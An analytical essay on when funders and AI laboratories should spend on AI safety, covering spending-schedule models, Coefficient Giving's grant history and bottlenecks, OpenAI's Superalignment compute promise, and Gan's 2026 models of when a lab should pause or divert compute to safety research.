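If the best schedule depends so much on when AGI arrives, better forecasts could be worth paying for. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated how much a funder would gain by changing its forecast and adjusting its spending to match. He compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to the Metaculus forecast at the time, which had a median of 2039.

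Moving from near certainty in the later forecast to near certainty in the earlier one raised the discounted chance of success by about 40 percent, and moving the other way raised it by about 20 percent. (The worked examples give 35 and 20 percent for the main model, and 45 and 18 percent for the capacity model.) On these figures, a funder who wrongly expects late AGI loses more than one who wrongly expects early AGI.

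Cook's discussion of the wider results contradicts this. Cook says the gains are largest for funders who are confident that AGI will come early and are wrong, especially if the problem is hard. That could be true for hard problems, because a funder who spends everything early may never reach the steep part of the curve. But Cook also makes the claim more generally, and it can't hold for the worked examples, which are for medium difficulty. The results therefore don't establish which mistake is worse.

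The more useful finding is that a funder that shifts its credence in one forecast by less than 10 percentage points gains almost nothing by changing its schedule, and even a shift from 40 to 60 percent matters little. Forecasting work is therefore most valuable to funders with strong views that new evidence could overturn. A funder that already divides its credence fairly evenly can probably stop refining the forecast and spend the time choosing grants.

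### How far to trust the schedules

Cook and Corlouer's model has around forty inputs. Cook estimated them, and wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". Some of the inputs have a large effect. For example, the steepness of the success curve for a medium problem is 0.10 in one place and 0.15 in another. The extra preparedness needed for a 50 percent chance of success is 22 units with the first value and 15 with the second.

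Some of the tests are also hard to interpret. One raises the research exponent from 0.3 to 0.45, which is meant to show what happens if returns diminish more slowly, and the funder spends faster. But the change also means that $400 million a year buys nearly 15 units of research instead of 6, so the funder may be spending faster simply because research is cheaper.

Cook later ran the model with random values for nearly all the inputs. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent afterwards. The run used few samples, and it allowed spending after a warning, which probably lowered the rates. Still, even the highest of these rates is far below 35 percent. A funder who was unsure of the inputs in 2022 had a good case for spending more than 3 percent a year, but a much weaker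 one for spending a third of its fund every year.

Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it leaves out research by anyone else. They argued that outside research can be ignored if there is little of it, and that the funder's schedule doesn't matter if there is a lot. Their argument leaves out the cases in between, where outsiders do much of the work and the funder can fill the gaps. The model also assumes that spending doesn't change when AGI arrives, and that AI doesn't make safety research more productive unless the user adds this effect. The schedule the computer finds may not be the best one, but this matters less than the guesses, since a better schedule would only increase the reported gains.

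Trammell thought the approach was largely right for someone who controls the whole field's budget. A funder with only part of it has to consider how other donors will respond, and his own game-theoretic work on this problem reached different conclusions. Cook replied that most funders of AI safety share a goal, so treating them as one funder works well enough. That seems reasonable for setting the field's total spending, but a small donor still has to base its own spending rate on what the others spend.

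Another reader suspected that a large increase in spending would do harm, for instance by giving the effective altruism movement a reputation for wasting money. They also suggested that funders might already be paying for every project that seemed worthwhile. In the model, there is always another project only slightly worse than the last. If good projects run out suddenly, the funder should first pay to create more, by training people and helping new organisations to start, and raise its other spending later. This objection seems stronger than the technical ones, because it applies even if all forty inputs are right.

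### Inputs that 2026 has overtaken

The $4 billion estimate was out of date within weeks, because more than half of the wealth behind it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. In the model, losing half of the starting money cuts the chance of success from 32 to 22 percent.

Funders may now have far more money. In September 2026, Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that another $40 billion a year depended on two companies selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). A richer fund should spend a larger share of its money, so this growth favours faster spending. But Chen suspects that the main funders' wealth depends heavily on AI companies, and asks how likely those companies are to lose 80 percent of their value within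 two years. One person Chen consulted had seen an estimate of 10 percent and would have guessed higher. The original model leaves out such a loss, because its return declines smoothly and never turns negative.

The median Metaculus forecast for AGI has also moved, from 2040 in October 2022 to 2030 now, which is only four years away. Even the shortest timeline in the original results was eight years.

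Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the price of influence needs updating. They assumed that a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and would eventually buy 2 percent as much. They estimated all past spending on influence at $167 million. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. That looks like the competition they expected, but by October 2026 the committee had gone a quarter without new donations. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of election money. Influence may be getting more expensive for a small donor while the safety side as a whole gains more of it.

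The assumption that safety research is independent of AI progress has aged worst. Dropping it would favour saving more for the last years before AGI, while the earlier arrival dates and the larger fund favour spending sooner. Updating the inputs one at a time could therefore give almost any answer.

### Newer schedules

Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, uses a much simpler rule. Dickens would like to give the same amount every year until AI transforms the world, after which the money won't matter. A donor who was certain this would happen in five years would give 20 percent of the starting fund each year, and a donor who was certain it would happen in ten would give 10 percent. If both are equally likely, the donor splits the fund equally between the two plans, giving 15 percent a year for five years and then 5 percent a year for another five.

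With a full distribution of dates, the share of the starting fund to spend in year T is the sum of p(t)/t over years t from T onwards, where p(t) is the probability that the transformation happens in year t. If the median date is seven years away, the funder spends about 20 percent of the starting fund in the first year and less each year after that. Dickens's 2021 model gave 5 percent a year for a median ten years away. The shorter interval can explain only part of the increase, because the new model, unlike the old one, treats leftover money as worthless.

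The new rule assumes that giving the same amount each year is best if the date of AGI is known, and it leaves out investment returns. A commenter objected that funds specialising in AI shares might earn 50 to 100 percent a year. Dickens, who usually assumes 5 percent after inflation, replied that a few excellent years are no reason to expect more of them, since other investors can see the same record. Leaving out returns makes little difference over seven years at 5 percent, but it would be a serious mistake if the commenter is right.

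In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 conversation, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson also base their case for saving partly on high returns. They think investments could plausibly grow by ten to a hundred times, and that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. By then, AI workers could do the work that organisations now struggle to hire people for. MacAskill and Davidson don't treat AGI as a deadline, whereas in the earlier models the outcome depends on what people have done before AGI arrives. MacAskill worries that the argument fails if good philanthropy depends on real-world lessons that no amount of AI labour can speed up.

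*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that MacAskill's draft had a large donor giving about 5 percent of its budget before the end of 2029, and argues for 30 to 50 percent. Spread evenly from August 2026, the draft's figure is roughly 1.5 percent of the budget a year, and Carol N's is 9 to 15 percent. Future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow as fast as anyone else's. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of a year's funding. If everyone's money grows tenfold first, the donor's $10 billion could be 1 percent of annual funding of a trillion dollars. Organisations also need time to grow, and donors need practice at giving large sums well.

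The argument about shares of funding is strong if a donor's impact depends on its share of the total, as logarithmic returns imply. It is weaker if AI labour creates so many good projects that a trillion dollars a year wouldn't fund them all. The AI workers may also arrive at the same time as the dangerous systems, which would leave little time to use the workers.

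## What funders and laboratories did, 2015 to 2026

Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and made its first AI grants in 2015. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Each year its staff have to choose between spending and waiting, with billions of dollars at stake. Until about 2025 they mostly waited, partly on purpose and partly because they couldn't find enough people and projects to fund.

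### A budget it didn't use up

In 2015, Good Ventures' *Giving Now vs. Later* prioritized building knowledge and capacity over investigating particular grants, much as Ord had advised a year earlier. The budget was 5 percent of available capital a year, and actual giving stayed well below that.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the case for saving in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)* (Karnofsky, 2016). He compared the good done by the "last dollar", meaning the money left to spend at the very end, with the good done by a gift to the best global health charities. Suppose there are four ways in which a funder might discover a use for billions of dollars that is five times as good as those charities, such as a large and urgent need for work on AI risk. If each has an independent 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34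 percent. Saved money is then worth at least 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much as a gift today, even if it does no good in the other cases.

Karnofsky called this very rough. It also assumes that the funder notices the better use in time to pay for it, which is the difficult part with AI. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, but he hadn't seen many projects to fund. He thought there might be billions of dollars' worth of projects in several years, partly because Open Philanthropy was trying to create the field that would propose them.

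The early grants were small or unusual. One of the first was $1.2 million to the Future of Life Institute in August 2015, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* puts the 2017 total for AI risk at about $40 million, but $30 million of that went to OpenAI and only $6.5 million went to the three main grants for technical safety research. In the same review, Karnofsky considered keeping money in reserve for work on the long-term future, which was "less shovel-ready" than other causes.

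Part of the problem was the difficulty of foreseeing what would help. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, says the staff couldn't tell whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it. They funded academic research, new institutions and training, and let grantees who disagreed pursue their own ideas. This was close to Ord's plan of building capacity first. The OpenAI grant is harder to reconcile with that plan, and one commenter in 2026 thought it looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. Since the grant made up three-quarters of the AI money in the year it was awarded, any verdict on the early giving depends heavily on how the grant is judged.

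### When spending fell behind

Saving exposed the fund to the stock market. In a 2024 review, Coefficient Giving reported that its available assets had fallen by about half during 2022, largely because Moskovitz held many shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company. By early 2024 the assets were still about 25 percent below their level at the end of 2021. The organisation paused new commitments on global catastrophic risks, a category that includes AI and pandemics, and resumed them in early 2023.

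Figures for its AI spending differ because people count different things. The second column of the table comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which is based on a search of the public grants database for work on risks from advanced AI. The other columns contain the organisation's own figures.

| Year | Outside count | Technical safety research | Technical safety, security and field building |
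|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | | |
| 2024 | $64 million | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | | | Over $1 billion expected |

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in March 2025 that its technical safety spending in 2024 had been "too slow" and that it was now trying to catch up. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people, and its search for an outside expert to lead the work had failed. It had also been disappointed by its earlier technical grants, and was slow to notice that better AI models were making new research more productive. Rising productivity had been a reason to wait, but Open Philanthropy kept waiting after much of the gain had arrived.

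The share of its money that the organisation was spending on AI is hard to estimate, because the same fortune also pays for global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts Moskovitz's wealth at over $12 billion. If a third of $12 billion was for AI, the totals in the last column come to about 4 percent of that third in 2024, 9 percent in 2025 and 25 percent in 2026. The recommended rates in the spending models of Dickens and of Cook and Corlouer range from 5 to 35 percent. But nobody has published how the fortune is divided between causes, and a larger share for AI would lower all three rates.

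### The acceleration of 2026

In March 2025, Berger called it an open question whether Good Ventures should spend significantly faster. A year later, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) said that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might do more good by creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. But by May, Coefficient Giving expected to give around $1 billion for AI that year, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

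Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives two main reasons for the change. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and new donors may soon bring much more money, which organisations can use well only if they have already grown. Because hiring and planning take time, Coefficient Giving considers money received today worth more than money received in two years.

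The grants have become much larger. Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Most grants now need active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received $10 million towards an AI safety institute 12 days after the first conversation.

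These are commitments, so $1 billion committed in 2026 doesn't mean $1 billion of research that year. Epoch AI's grant pays for about $23 million of work a year. If AGI arrives in 2027, some of the money will still be in grantees' bank accounts, where it will have protected people no better than if the funder had saved it. But a grantee with three years of funding can hire staff on longer contracts and start projects with several stages, which it couldn't do if the money stayed with the funder.

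### How much the field has grown

Stephen McAleese listed AI safety organisations and estimated the staff of each, which gave totals of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. These totals imply growth of about 40 percent a year, well above the 17 percent behind Ord's hundredfold figure. Some of the increase may come from a more complete list. The totals also don't show how many people joined the field because of grants and how many joined because ChatGPT led them to think AI mattered.

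The most common example of successful field building is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Coefficient Giving made its first grant to the programme's forerunner in 2019. It was $250,000 for what was then a side project of some students connected with Stanford. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. (Berger, who cites this figure, notes that his wife works there.)

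The 80 percent figure comes from the programme itself and covers where alumni work now, not where they would have worked without MATS. The programme admits only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and those it admits are often talented and keen enough to enter the field anyway. If 60 out of 100 fellows would have joined the field without the programme, and 80 did join, it added 20 people, each at five times the price per fellow. The programme might also have made the other 60 better researchers or brought them in a year sooner, which matters a lot if AGI is close.

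A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 70 percent of those applicants also ended up in safety work, the programme's effect on entry would be closer to 10 percentage points than 80. Even this comparison could overstate the effect if the number of jobs were fixed, because a fellow who got one would have kept somebody else out.

Berger uses MATS to show that the effects of early grants compound. It is a good example of Ord's growth argument, since a small grant in 2019 helped start a programme that now trains hundreds of people. But this was one of the funder's best grants, and the average early grant must have done worse. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, reports training more than 4,500 people, but it is even harder to estimate how many extra researchers that produced.

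In 2024, Coefficient Giving estimated that the set of projects worth funding in global catastrophic risks had been growing by around 50 percent a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. It attributed this to growth in the community working on those risks. Coefficient Giving's own early grants had helped that community grow, so if every funder had responded to the growth by waiting for more good projects, there would have been far fewer to choose from later.

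### Is money the constraint?

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over several years, but that there are too few grantmakers to decide where the money should go. A new grantmaker could probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have directed usually stays unspent for another year.

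The shortage had been building for some time. Between 2019 and 2022, grants for global catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff only doubled, so each person was handling, on average, more than three and a half times as much money. In 2024 Coefficient Giving admitted that it had hired too slowly.

A commenter on the recruitment post doubted the constraint was so strict. They named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. They also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, hires temporary grantmakers who give away millions after investigating for a month or two. If that works, a much larger funder should be able to do the same.

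A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that good organisations can have funding gaps because they want money from other donors, or because their next project would do some good but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. Staff may also have funded them recently, or not have had time to look at them again. Only the last two reasons are about staff time. The grantmaker added that the new staff would spend much of their time finding founders for projects that don't exist yet, which takes far longer than judging applications.

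The commenter seems right that the organisation could give away some more money quickly, and the grantmaker seems right that this wouldn't solve the larger problem, since another $50 million for five established groups is tiny compared with tens of billions. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they want to support, such as policy work in many neglected countries. If so, an extra dollar is worth most when it helps to produce future grantmakers, founders and research managers, because paying for another ordinary project does less to relieve the shortage.

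Technical research in 2025 is a partial counterexample. Coefficient Giving published a detailed request for proposals, simplified its approval process and more than tripled the number of its technical safety grants in a year, to over 200. Suitable researchers must have existed already, or the field couldn't have absorbed the money so fast. Nobody can judge yet whether the quality of the grants fell sharply. If it didn't, a good part of the earlier shortage came from how the funder sought and approved grants.

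Who gives the money can matter as well. Coefficient Giving claims in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it can usually offer other donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grants. Some policy groups need donors from their own country or political side, and others refuse to take most of their money from one source. A group that caps Good Ventures at half its budget can accept another dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar someone else gives. Coefficient Giving advises such donors and wants more of them, so it has a reason to be optimistic about the multiplier, but the mechanism is plausible.

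### The money that may be coming

Total giving is rising quickly. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 survey of the main funders, implies that they gave about $550 million in 2025 and will give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are guesses, and the totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. The $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes from doubling its total for the first half of the year. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate based on $130 million of grants so far.

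Anthropic's employees and founders could add much more funding once they can sell their shares. The usual argument for giving before then is that money is scarcer now. Suppose the field does $1 billion of work before a wave of new donations, which then pays for another $10 billion of work. If knowledge accumulates, returns are logarithmic and AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving before the wave, a dollar spent now is worth 3.75 times as much as a dollar spent after it.

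All of that advantage comes from the 20 percent chance that AGI arrives before the wave. If AGI is certain to arrive after it, both dollars add to the same $11 billion and do equal good. Under the flow assumption, a dollar spent now helps only if AGI arrives before the wave, but it then adds to $1 billion instead of $10 billion, so it is still worth 2.5 times as much as a later one. The case for giving before the new donors therefore depends on whether AGI might come first and whether the new money arrives, and not much on whether safety knowledge lasts.

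Coefficient Giving had expected the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, to grant tens of billions of dollars for global catastrophic risks. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. When FTX went bankrupt later that year, some grantees never received promised money they had planned around, and others had to return what they had received.

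The expected billions had also changed how other people spent. Open Philanthropy lowered its standards because money seemed plentiful, and helped to buy Wytham Abbey, a venue near Oxford that critics soon called a castle. Open Philanthropy later asked the owners to sell it. Berger regrets the damage to other people's reputations, but not that a grant looked worse after the money disappeared. He argues that if a funder's expected money halves and all its old grants still look as attractive, it had been spending too cautiously.

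Coefficient Giving also assumes logarithmic returns by default. After the collapse, it expected the field to have less than half as much money in future and concluded that its own grants for catastrophic risks had become more than twice as cost-effective. Funders who had saved money through the boom could now achieve unusually much with it. Coefficient Giving helped some of the grantees who had lost their funding.

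If there is a 50 percent chance that the $10 billion in the earlier example never arrives, and knowledge accumulates, a dollar spent now is worth about 1.5 times as much as one spent later, down from 3.75. Giving early is still better, but a 10 percent annual return for five years, or a modest improvement in research, would cancel that advantage. A donor who is confident that the Anthropic money will arrive therefore has a strong reason to give quickly, while one who worries that it could disappear, as FTX's did, has a decent reason to hold some back.

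Even if the money comes, the shortage of grantmakers limits what funders can do with it at first. That is a reason to spend now on people who could manage it, as Coefficient Giving is trying to do, but not to rush money to whichever organisations are easiest to fund.

### A promise of computing power

Laboratories also plan to spend on safety later, and outsiders have much less control over whether they do. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to align AI far more capable than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to that date, which excluded anything it acquired later. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled each year, the promised amount would have been only about 2 percent of the total after two years.

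The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 percent and that the company's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests. The four years would have run until mid-2027, so OpenAI could in theory have provided most of the computing power near the end if it had kept the team.

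OpenAI did better with a smaller commitment to outside researchers. In December 2023 it announced $10 million in grants for safety research, and *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $9.9 million of this in its 2024 total. Such grants are easier to deliver than computing power because no other team needs the $10 million to finish a product, whereas other teams could use the safety team's chips to train or sell models.

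The same overview estimated what companies spend on safety from the size of their safety teams. It multiplied the number of researchers by an average salary, then doubled the result to cover other costs, and got $32 million a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Conjecture together. The factor of two was a compromise between the ratios of total expenses to wages at two non-profits, which were 1.6 at MIRI and 3.3 at Redwood Research. Large laboratories probably spend far more on computing power per researcher than these non-profits do, so the estimate is likely to be too low. It also doesn't show what share of a company's computing power goes to safety.

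To check a promise like OpenAI's, outsiders would need to know the share devoted to safety research every year, measured under a fixed definition. Otherwise, a company could raise its reported share substantially by counting work it would have done anyway, such as training models on human feedback, which makes them both safer and easier to sell.

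## Gan's 2026 models: when a laboratory should do its safety research

Even if a laboratory gives safety research all the computing power (compute) it has promised, it still has to decide when to use it. Two papers that Gan published in November 2026 study this choice over an assumed eighteen-month period, during which AI goes from being able to fully automate software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. The same chips can run safety experiments, train stronger models or serve paying customers. Safety knowledge accumulates in both papers' models, so it is usually better to do the research early. The papers are most useful for showing how much would have to change before waiting became better.

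### Proposals to slow AI down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AI above a given capability level gets built. Gan lists the group's four options. A government could order a temporary pause, or require each company to reserve, for example, 70 percent of its compute for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. It could also make companies do their AI research with models from nine months earlier, or cap the existential risk that each company creates at, say, 1 percent a month. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the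 Frontier* that slower progress could allow a year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing.

The extra time is useful only if safety research turns it into protection. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need only about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan lets each level of capability arrive at most twelve months late.

### The danger of staying and the danger of moving

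The hazard rate in both papers is

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S).

F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the climb, and v is the speed at which it rises. h(F) is the danger of each month that a model of that capability is in use. k(F) is the danger of each step forward, since training a stronger model creates something whose behaviour nobody has seen. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and every 0.69 added to S halves both dangers.

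Gan compares this to mountaineering. Cold and thin air make every day at altitude dangerous, and every stretch of climbing adds a risk of falling. Resting at a camp removes the risk of a fall but not the danger of the altitude. Similarly, a laboratory that pauses avoids the risks of training stronger models but still faces those of its current model, which remains in use. If it only slows down, it takes all the same steps and spends longer at each level. For example, if safety research achieves nothing, reserving compute for customers and safety raises the probability of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points in Gan's version of the rule, because the climb in capability takes thirty months instead of eighteen.

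The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over the climb is 75 percent. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, with half going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. (Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.) Better models also speed up the research that produces their successors. The laboratory therefore covers only about 30 percent of the climb in the first twelve months and the whole upper half in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger occurs.

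### What a month's pause is worth

Suppose the laboratory stops improving its models for a month, does safety research, and then carries on exactly as it would have done. The month adds m units of knowledge, which lowers the remaining hazard, A, by about the fraction m, and so saves about m × A. But the current model is still in use, which adds a month of its hazard, w = h(F) × e^(−S). The net saving is

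mA − w.

At the usual 5 percent safety share, m is 0.086. The remaining hazard at the start is 1.386, so a month of research removes about 0.119. The first model isn't very dangerous, so w is only about 0.002. Subtracting it leaves a net saving of 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

The table repeats the calculation for later months of the full-speed climb, using Gan's equations.

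| Month | Share of climb completed | Remaining hazard (A) | Hazard research removes (mA) | Hazard waiting adds (w) | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 29% | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 49% | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 15.9 | 59% | 0.93 | 0.080 | 0.082 | about 0 |
| 17 | 75% | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The net saving falls below zero at month 15.9. About two thirds of the danger is still ahead then, so new knowledge still has plenty to reduce. The pause stops being worthwhile because another month with the current model now adds as much risk as a month of research removes.

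The last date at which a pause is worthwhile depends on what the laboratory does with the compute it frees. If it moves all of its capability compute into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and a pause is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, it learns at half the usual speed, from studying models already in use, and a pause is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

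A funder who saves money for later doesn't hold back AI progress, so the simpler rule for when to spend a dollar has no term like w. For a laboratory, w is the main argument against pausing late.

### A pause of a year

Each month of learning leaves less danger for the next month to remove, so a year-long pause is worth less than twelve times as much as a one-month pause. Gan compares start dates for a twelve-month pause in which the laboratory moves its capability compute into safety. After the pause, the laboratory follows its original path exactly a year late.

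The comparison varies how productive safety research becomes and how long its results last. Research might be three times as productive at the end of the climb in capability as at the start, because researchers have better tools and better models to study. Knowledge might also lose half its value over the climb. It loses value as the laboratory makes progress rather than as time passes, so it doesn't go out of date during a pause.

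| Research productivity at the top | Knowledge that survives the climb | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30.2% | 27.1% |

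Tripling the productivity of research doesn't justify any wait, because most of the increase comes late. Capability rises slowly at first, so by month 9 research is only about 22 percent more productive. A year's pause at the start removes about 89 percent of all later hazard, and a pause at month 9 would remove about 93 percent. By then, however, the laboratory has faced about 6 percent of the danger without the extra protection, and the pause itself is more dangerous because the current model is stronger.

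Depreciation on its own barely matters either. Waiting until month 2.1 gains 0.03 percentage points, which is nothing given how rough the inputs are.

The two changes make more of a difference together. Knowledge from a pause at the start then removes about 67 percent of the hazard at the top of the climb, compared with about 79 percent for a pause at month 9. Waiting lowers the final risk by about 3 points, but a laboratory that paused immediately would still get 94 percent of the possible reduction.

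Pausing too late can be a much worse mistake. With lasting knowledge and constant productivity, the same pause leaves a risk of about 15 percent if it starts at month 0, 31 percent at month 12 and 50 percent at month 15. A laboratory waiting for better research tools therefore needs to know fairly accurately how far its AI capabilities have advanced, while progress is speeding up.

Waiting helps more if the whole climb takes thirty-six months. With both changes, the best start is then month 26, and waiting until that month lowers the risk by about 6 points instead of 3. If knowledge lasts, the best start is still month 0.

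### If a regulator caps the monthly danger

A pause that minimises the total danger can still leave some months more dangerous than a regulator would accept. Gan's first paper is mainly about whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the monthly hazard and a limit on delay. The main example caps the combined hazard from three companies at 0.0492 a month, which a full-speed climb would exceed after month 13.

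With no safety knowledge, the hazard from just having the final model in use would be about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety, so the research takes at least 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, counting the 18-month climb and the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no schedule can meet both the hazard cap and the limit on delay.

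One schedule comes fairly close to this limit. The laboratory puts all its compute into safety for a year and then repeats the full-speed climb. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This schedule keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed, and at that productivity the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for thirty months but lose only 13 percent of the value of five years' services, because compute grows so fast that most of that value comes after the climb. The model leaves out prices and profits, however, and it is hard to imagine a company surviving thirty months without revenue.

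A cap can also push the best pause later. This happens when productivity triples, half the knowledge is lost and the cap is a looser 0.15 a month. If a twelve-month pause starts before month 13.5, the laboratory eventually breaks the cap, because too little of the knowledge from the pause survives to protect people from the final models. If the pause starts after month 15.8, the laboratory has already broken the cap. The best permitted pause lowers total risk by 43 points, compared with 48 if the regulator cared only about total risk.

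### Using more compute for safety at the start

In a second paper, Gan considers how a laboratory should divide its compute throughout the climb, without necessarily pausing. In the model, a regulator tries to minimise the probability of catastrophe while limiting the services that customers lose. The main result on timing is that safety should get the most compute relative to customers at the start, and less and less after that.

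Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the remaining hazard. Customers also lose less when the laboratory diverts a share of its compute early, because it has less compute and its models are less capable. By the end of the growth in compute, one percent of the laboratory's compute is eight times as much as at the start, and it runs a far better model.

The table compares three schedules. Under each, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the climb. None of the schedules changes capability research, so no model arrives late.

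| Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for about the first year, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway up | 51.0% |

Better timing alone therefore lowers the risk by almost 7 points, and the simple schedule with one change gets most of that.

The laboratory could also take compute from capability research, which slows the growth of capability and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. At this loss of service to customers, the option lowers the risk by less than one further point. It becomes much more valuable if the regulator accepts larger losses of service, because customers find each further unit of compute harder to give up.

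Rising research productivity could reverse the schedule. If σ is the knowledge that a month of research produces at the usual safety share, safety's compute should rise relative to customers' only if

growth rate of σ > λ/A + (G/2 − r) + μv/2.

λ/A is the share of the remaining danger that passes each month. G/2 − r is the growth in the value of a share of compute to customers, after discounting, and comes to 5.5 percent a month. The last term, μv/2, is the further growth that comes from better models. Neither λ/A nor μv/2 can be negative, so safety research has to become more than 5.5 percent more productive every month, which means almost doubling in a year.

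That is only the minimum. On the full-speed path, the right-hand side rises from about 7 percent a month at the start to 14 percent at month 12, so a threefold rise over the whole climb isn't fast enough at any point.

Much of this result comes from an assumption about compute. In Gan's baseline, learning depends on the share of compute that safety gets, not the amount, so five percent of the laboratory's compute produces no more knowledge at the end of the climb than at the start, even though it is eight times as much compute. This would make sense if safety research had to keep up with a frontier growing just as fast, but it gives early work a large advantage. If the part of research that uses compute instead scaled with the square root of the amount, the growth of compute would cancel out of the condition. At the start of the climb, further productivity growth above about 1.5 percent a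 month would then reverse the schedule.

The direction of the schedule also depends on valuing services equally at every date, apart from ordinary discounting. Gan sets a fixed limit on lost services, which leaves out the argument from growth models that people will pay more for safety as they get richer.

### How much depends on the inputs

The 75 percent risk has little effect on the best time to pause. If every hazard is a third as large, mA and w are too, so the best date is the same and only the size of the benefit changes. If the full-speed climb has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, a year's pause at the start lowers it to about 3 percent. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which AI researchers' median answers were 5 to 10 percent.

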